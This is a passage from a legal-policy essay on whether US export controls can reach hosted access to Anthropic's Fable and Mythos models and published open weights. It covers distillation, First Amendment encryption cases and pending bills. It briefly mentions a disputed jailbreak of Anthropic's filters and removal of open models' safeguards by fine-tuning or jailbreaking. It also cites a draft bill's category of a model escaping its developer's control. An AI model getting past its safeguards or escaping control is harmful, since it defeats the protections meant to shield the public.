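Commerce never publicly explained why access should count as a release, so outside lawyers have had to guess its argument. One possible argument rests on distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train its own model. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract capabilities from its models this way. If training on enough answers can reproduce much of what a model does, Commerce could argue that selling access amounts to handing over the model piece by piece.

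The Harvard essay answers this by pointing out that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. It would be odd for BIS to ignore that risk and still treat a single prompt as a release because somebody might send millions more.

The analogy is limited because the exemption helps only with foreign users inside the United States. For users abroad, Anthropic would have to rely on the simpler point that it sends them answers, not a program. Distillation is also a poor match for the concern the government stated in June, because the Amazon researchers had made Fable find vulnerabilities, which is a different problem from copying it. A concern about copying would suggest limiting bulk use, since someone who asks a few questions a day, such as a lawyer in Toronto, isn't distilling the model.

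### Are the answers themselves controlled?

Rozenshtein offers a better theory for the government, that an individual answer may be "technology" under the EAR. The term covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks. If Fable gave a foreign user instructions that met this definition, the answer would plainly reveal technology, whether or not the user had received any part of the model.

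This theory seems sound for some answers. An American engineer who emails controlled technical data to a colleague in Beijing has exported it, and it is hard to see why it would matter that a model wrote the email. But most of what Fable produces has nothing to do with controlled items, and information that is already public falls outside the EAR under § 734.7. To use the theory, Commerce would need to identify the kinds of answers it wanted to control and the items they related to. Lutnick identified neither in his letter, which required a license for "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model" regardless of what a user asked them.

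Rozenshtein recognizes that a ban on all foreign use would need the further justification that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The order's legality therefore depends partly on the disputed jailbreak. Such a ban would also regulate answers that no one has yet asked for, which the Harvard essay suggests are only "potential access" in the sense BIS used in 2016.

The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia do cover some cloud services, but under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). IEEPA regulates "transactions", a wider term than "exports", and the Commerce Department can't simply apply that term under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). IEEPA also bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

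### Is a hosted model "published"?

The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic had a "plausible out" in § 734.7, the exclusion for published technology and software. Anthropic described Fable as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It also sold Fable by subscription, and the regulation lists subscriptions that anyone can buy as an example of publication.

This argument is weak when applied to the model itself. Unlike journal subscribers, who receive the journal, Fable subscribers receive no copy of the model that they could pass on, so it is difficult to say that Anthropic made it available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The argument is even weaker for Mythos, because Anthropic chose who could use it.

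The argument works better as a reply to Commerce. If using Fable reveals its technology, then Anthropic was revealing it to anyone who signed up, which looks a lot like publication. If using Fable reveals nothing about how it works, the model is unpublished, but there has been no release either. Commerce would need to show that each user receives enough to count as an export, but that the public receives too little to count as publication. It might be able to do so by citing Anthropic's terms of use or safeguards as restrictions, but Lutnick did not make that argument in his letter.

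### Why downloadable weights would have escaped

If Anthropic had posted Fable's weights on June 9 for anyone to download and share, they would have been published and so not subject to the EAR. Section 744.22 applies only to items subject to the EAR, so Lutnick could not have used it to require a license for further copies, even copies sent to a Chinese military laboratory. Amending § 734.7 would also have come too late, because people around the world would already have had the files.

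The law therefore gave Commerce arguable authority over the hosted model, which was easier to control than a downloaded copy would be. Because Anthropic hosted Fable, it could keep customer data for 30 days to look for attacks, add a new classifier within weeks, and shut the service down in an evening. A developer can do none of this to a copy on someone else's computer. The House members asked Lutnick whether publicly available open-weight models had the same capability of concern. Anthropic's tests suggest that the answer was yes for the Amazon demonstration, since Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models.

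Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives the usual reason for not controlling open weights, that nobody can contain them once they are published. That explains why a control would fail after publication, but not why a hosted model should face a stricter rule. Commerce might also act earlier. Weights are unpublished and generally subject to the EAR until the developer uploads them, so BIS could send the developer a letter before then. It is an open question whether such a letter could lawfully stop an upload that would itself take the weights outside the EAR, and a court would also have to consider the First Amendment.

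### What happened to the lawsuit, and to the letters

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23 in federal district court in Washington, DC. It had built its platform on Fable and claimed a contractual right to use it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company asked the court to vacate the order and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA. One of its lawyers said the case was about whether an agency "can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The case, *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* (No. 1:26-cv-02225), could have settled whether access is an export, but Legion dropped it after Anthropic restored service, and no judge ruled on either question.

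Commerce has not conceded the point either. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks" and said a license was "no longer" required, which implies that one had been. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next AI company to cooperate. President Trump's executive order of June 2 had set up only a voluntary arrangement, in which developers can show the government new models up to 30 days before release. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if its developer doesn't take part, and that companies now know this.

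No similar letter to another model developer appears to have become public since, but BIS sends these letters privately, and a company might comply without disclosing it. The government may not need to send many such letters if companies agree to its requests. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. A company preparing a major launch has good reason to agree to such a request, even if its lawyers think Commerce would lose in court.

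Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could act more openly by placing models above a stated technical threshold in ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items that the control list doesn't yet cover. Developers would then know in advance which models concerned the government. But listing a model would not make hosted use of it an export. To control that use, Commerce would still need either a convincing argument that it involves a release or the power that the Senate bill would grant.

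## Should published research and open weights stay uncontrolled?

The case for leaving published papers outside export controls is strong. Open weights are a harder question because someone who downloads a capable model needs only the hardware to run it, whereas applying a new training method from a paper still takes data, engineers and a lot of chips. Section 734.7 excludes both from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) because its test is whether the material is publicly available, regardless of what it can do.

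### Papers

Researchers find mistakes by showing unfinished work to other people, and in machine learning many of those people are foreign citizens. If papers lost the exclusion, an author would have to classify a draft before sending it to a referee in Beijing, and a university would have to consider whether foreign citizens were attending a seminar. Somebody would have to check each draft, even though most would be EAR99 and need no license.

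Some papers could help a rival. A method that halved the cost of training, for example, might help a Chinese laboratory more than a shipment of chips would. But the companies most likely to find such a method already tend to keep it secret, as BIS noted in January 2025, so controls on papers would mainly restrict academics. The government can also classify the most sensitive research it funds, which is the preferred approach under NSDD-189.

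In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment's protection of free speech clearly covers research papers, probably covers algorithms, and probably doesn't cover weights.

### The test of marginal risk

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, recommended monitoring open weights instead of restricting them. It considered marginal risks and benefits, meaning those that releasing a model's weights adds to what closed models and other existing technologies already create. A model that repeats textbook information about a toxin adds little risk, but one that can guide a beginner through the steps textbooks leave out adds much more, unless people can already get that guidance elsewhere.

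NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at the time or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence, and act if the risks grew. BIS cited NTIA's report when it left open weights out of ECCN 4E091.

The test still seems right, but the facts have changed. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan et al., 2026) describes open models as rapidly closing the performance gap with closed ones. It also notes that users can get around a downloaded model's safeguards by fine-tuning or jailbreaking it. Unlike the provider of a hosted model, the developer can't add new safeguards once the model has been downloaded. The developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to undo than a trained refusal, but a user who has that material can still train the model on it later.

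There is also now some evidence of misuse. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. This gives only limited support for narrowing the exclusion, because the agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Some attackers also used resold access instead of open models, so removing open models would have raised attackers' costs without necessarily stopping them.

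### What Chinese models do to the argument

A US license requirement for open weights would mainly bind American developers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed the idea on August 5, 2025, when OpenAI released two open-weight models. He wrote that "America needs to offer the best open models for innovators to build on", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official*.

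Schiffer (2026), in Just Security, argues that shutting down American open-weight work probably wouldn't slow China and would push the rest of the world toward Chinese models. Most governments, universities and startups can't afford to train an advanced model from scratch, so they will build on whatever they can download. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), Chinese laboratories are already the global default for open weights, even though independent testing found their models much easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones.

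The strength of this argument depends on how good the available substitute is. If a Chinese company has already posted a model that can find the same software flaws, blocking an American one achieves very little. But if an American company is about to post a model well ahead of anything people can download, a delay could keep that capability from attackers for months. Defenders would also have to wait, unless they had access to a hosted version. Strong Chinese models are therefore a reason to leave most American releases uncontrolled, but not those whose dangerous capabilities would exceed those of any model people can already download.

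By the summer of 2026, some officials had moved from promoting American open models to threatening Chinese ones. SiliconANGLE reports that Commerce considered adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List. A listing restricts exports to the listed laboratory, not downloads from it, so SiliconANGLE overstates its effect by describing it as an effective ban on American companies using the laboratories' models without a license. Sharma (2026) reports in Lawfare that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said sanctions were "on the table".

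Nvidia responded by organizing an open letter against limits on open weights. In the copy posted by Microsoft (2026), the signatories argue that open models give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. OpenAI and Google signed after their absence drew attention, but ComplexDiscovery found Anthropic and Amazon still missing from a version with 77 names. More than 230 companies and organizations eventually backed the letter. Many signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that open models run on. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it sells access to closed models.

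Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He would rather control exports of powerful chips and prevent large-scale distillation. Masnick (2026), writing in Techdirt, was unconvinced and accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good.

MacCarthy (2026), in Tech Policy Press, takes a position between these two. He calls a ban "a terrible idea" but says the industry campaign went too far, because rejecting a ban doesn't mean open models should escape the risk-reduction duties that closed models face. That seems right, and it weakens the case for using export law at all. If a model is dangerous in anyone's hands, an American criminal could do harm with it without anyone exporting it.

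### Where export controls could still work

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage that others have to pass through and that a few companies or officials can close.

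Under the current rules, the clearest point for BIS to intervene is before publication, when it can still send the developer an "is informed" letter. Nobody can recall a posted file, which is the usual objection to controls but also a reason to act early. It is unclear whether an "is informed" letter can stop an upload. BIS could settle this by amending § 734.7 to keep a defined class of weights under control even after publication, as it already does for some encryption software. It would then need a workable definition of the class. In 2025 BIS used the number of training operations, which is a poor measure of whether a model can help someone attack a power grid.

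Access could also come in stages. An essay in Just Security on software exports recommends deciding access model by model and limiting only the higher-risk models to vetted researchers. It opposes broader controls because developers would have to check every user's identity, which would end open access while doing little to prevent domestic misuse. Staged release also has a legal benefit, because weights shared only with selected laboratories are probably unpublished, so BIS would keep its authority over them while outsiders tested the model.

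Controls can also target chips, as BIS's already do. Its November 2026 rule on remote computing can limit the large-scale use of open models, but it won't stop a small criminal group with a few rented servers.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls for abandoning export controls that don't achieve their aims and looks instead to the firms that provide access to models. These hosting companies are in a better position to notice attackers. They can watch for attacks and close accounts, whether the weights are open or closed, but they can't stop a customer who downloads the weights and runs them elsewhere.

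### Bills that could reach open weights

Congress came closest to authorizing export controls on open models with the ENFORCE Act of 2024. The bill would have given Commerce express authority to control exports of AI systems that threaten national security, and to stop Americans from helping foreigners build them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it that May, but it died when the Congress ended. CEPA, a think tank, reported at the time that Biden officials were privately saying the security risks outweighed the costs, but it asked how the government could restrict the movement of open-source software.

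In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a blunter bill, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which would ban exports of AI technology to China. A court could read the ban to cover posting model weights on a website that people in China can access.

The newer proposals regulate releases instead of exports. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The power to block models would matter more for open weights than for hosted models, because the government can still shut down a hosted model after a mistake. But it would cover open weights only if Congress treated posting them as a release, and it would have to apply before the weights are uploaded.

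A draft bill that Anthropic circulated would let the government block a model's launch only if the model posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now.

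Representative Ted Lieu's bill would require AI companies to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). No developer could shut down copies of a model whose weights other people had downloaded, so the requirement would effectively ban releasing open models unless Congress exempted them.

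Another bill would instead promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### What the encryption cases decided

Any control on publishing weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge, and the closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required licenses to export encryption software.

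Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written, along with a paper explaining it. The government told him he needed a license, and he sued. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him 2–1. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it happens. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, let them delay decisions indefinitely, and didn't allow applicants to challenge a denial in court. The majority stressed that it was not calling all software expressive, and it did not rule on object code.

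The court withdrew the ruling less than five months later, in September 1999, so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Commerce then relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never produced a decision. Bernstein renewed his challenge, but a district court dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it wouldn't enforce the remaining rules against him. Lawyers still cite the 1999 opinion for its reasoning, but it isn't binding precedent.

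*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is narrower and still good law. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for his computer law course. A district court ruled against him because it considered such code mainly functional. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and compared it to a musical score, which musicians can read even though most people can't. It also held that the government may regulate what code does if the rule serves a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back because the regulations had changed, and did not decide whether the old ones were constitutional.

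Neither case therefore established a right to publish any program, regardless of what it does. A year after *Junger*, another appeals court agreed in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* that code is speech. It still upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

### Do weights resemble source code?

Model weights resemble object code more than source code. A programmer can read source code and learn how its author solved a problem, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. Rozenshtein (2024) makes this distinction in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, arguing that people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights function mainly as instructions for a machine.

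The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, and the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors new technology, raised First Amendment concerns about restricting open models when NTIA asked for comments in 2024. CDT (2024) warned that the government might have to tailor its policies on open models to satisfy the amendment, and the Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the amendment limits the government's power over publishing and using them. An essay in Lawfare goes further and argues that language models have a strong claim to count as "pure speech" because developers build them out of human expression. That status would subject most controls to the strictest review courts apply.

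That last argument seems too broad. A machine made from speech is not necessarily speech, and the person who posts the weights may not know or agree with what the model will write. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* similarly argues that outputs are not well understood as one human communicating with another, but it concedes that weights and outputs have some First Amendment dimension. Researchers study weights to learn how models work, and posting them lets others check a published result. A developer who released weights with a paper, mainly so that other scientists could examine them, would have a much better case than a company distributing a product.

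The Supreme Court hasn't addressed the question. A lower court could reasonably hold that weights aren't speech, or that they are speech but a narrow control on dangerous models passes the test in *Junger*.

### Licensing with safeguards

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime for them should include First Amendment protections. This is a sensible hedge, because a regime without protections could be struck down when the government needs it if courts decide that weights are speech. If courts decide otherwise, the protections will have slowed the government somewhat.

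The leading case on those protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors, and Maryland convicted him even though the state conceded that the censors would have approved the film. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It held that a film censor must either grant a license or go to court within a short, fixed period. The censor must also prove that the film is unprotected, and the court must decide promptly. Under other cases, officials must have clear standards, so that they can't refuse a license because they dislike the speaker.

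Mark and Scher list similar safeguards for AI licensing. They also suggest borrowing from how regulators approve aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants, but that approach conflicts with the safeguards over who bears the burden of proof. A drug company has to show that its product is safe and effective before selling it, whereas under *Freedman* the government would have to show that the weights were dangerous. That difference could decide a case about a new model, because both sides may be unsure what it can do.

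BIS's system falls well short of *Freedman*. An "is informed" letter can arrive without warning and stay in force indefinitely, as the order to Anthropic might have done. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts BIS's decisions from the ordinary law on court review of agencies, so a developer would have to bring constitutional claims or argue that the agency had exceeded its powers. Under a regime built on *Freedman*, a developer might submit a model before posting it, and the agency might have 30 days to test it against published thresholds. The upload would then go ahead unless the agency persuaded a judge to stop it. Anthropic's draft bill has one of these features, according to The Next Web, since the government would have to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent.

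The government could argue that a licensing system for model weights doesn't need the full procedural safeguards of *Freedman v. Maryland*. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit system that ignores the content of speech doesn't need them all, though it still needs adequate standards and access to the courts. A license based only on whether a model can carry out cyberattacks might qualify for the same treatment. It would be less likely to qualify if officials also considered the political views in a model's output or how willing its developer had been to cooperate.
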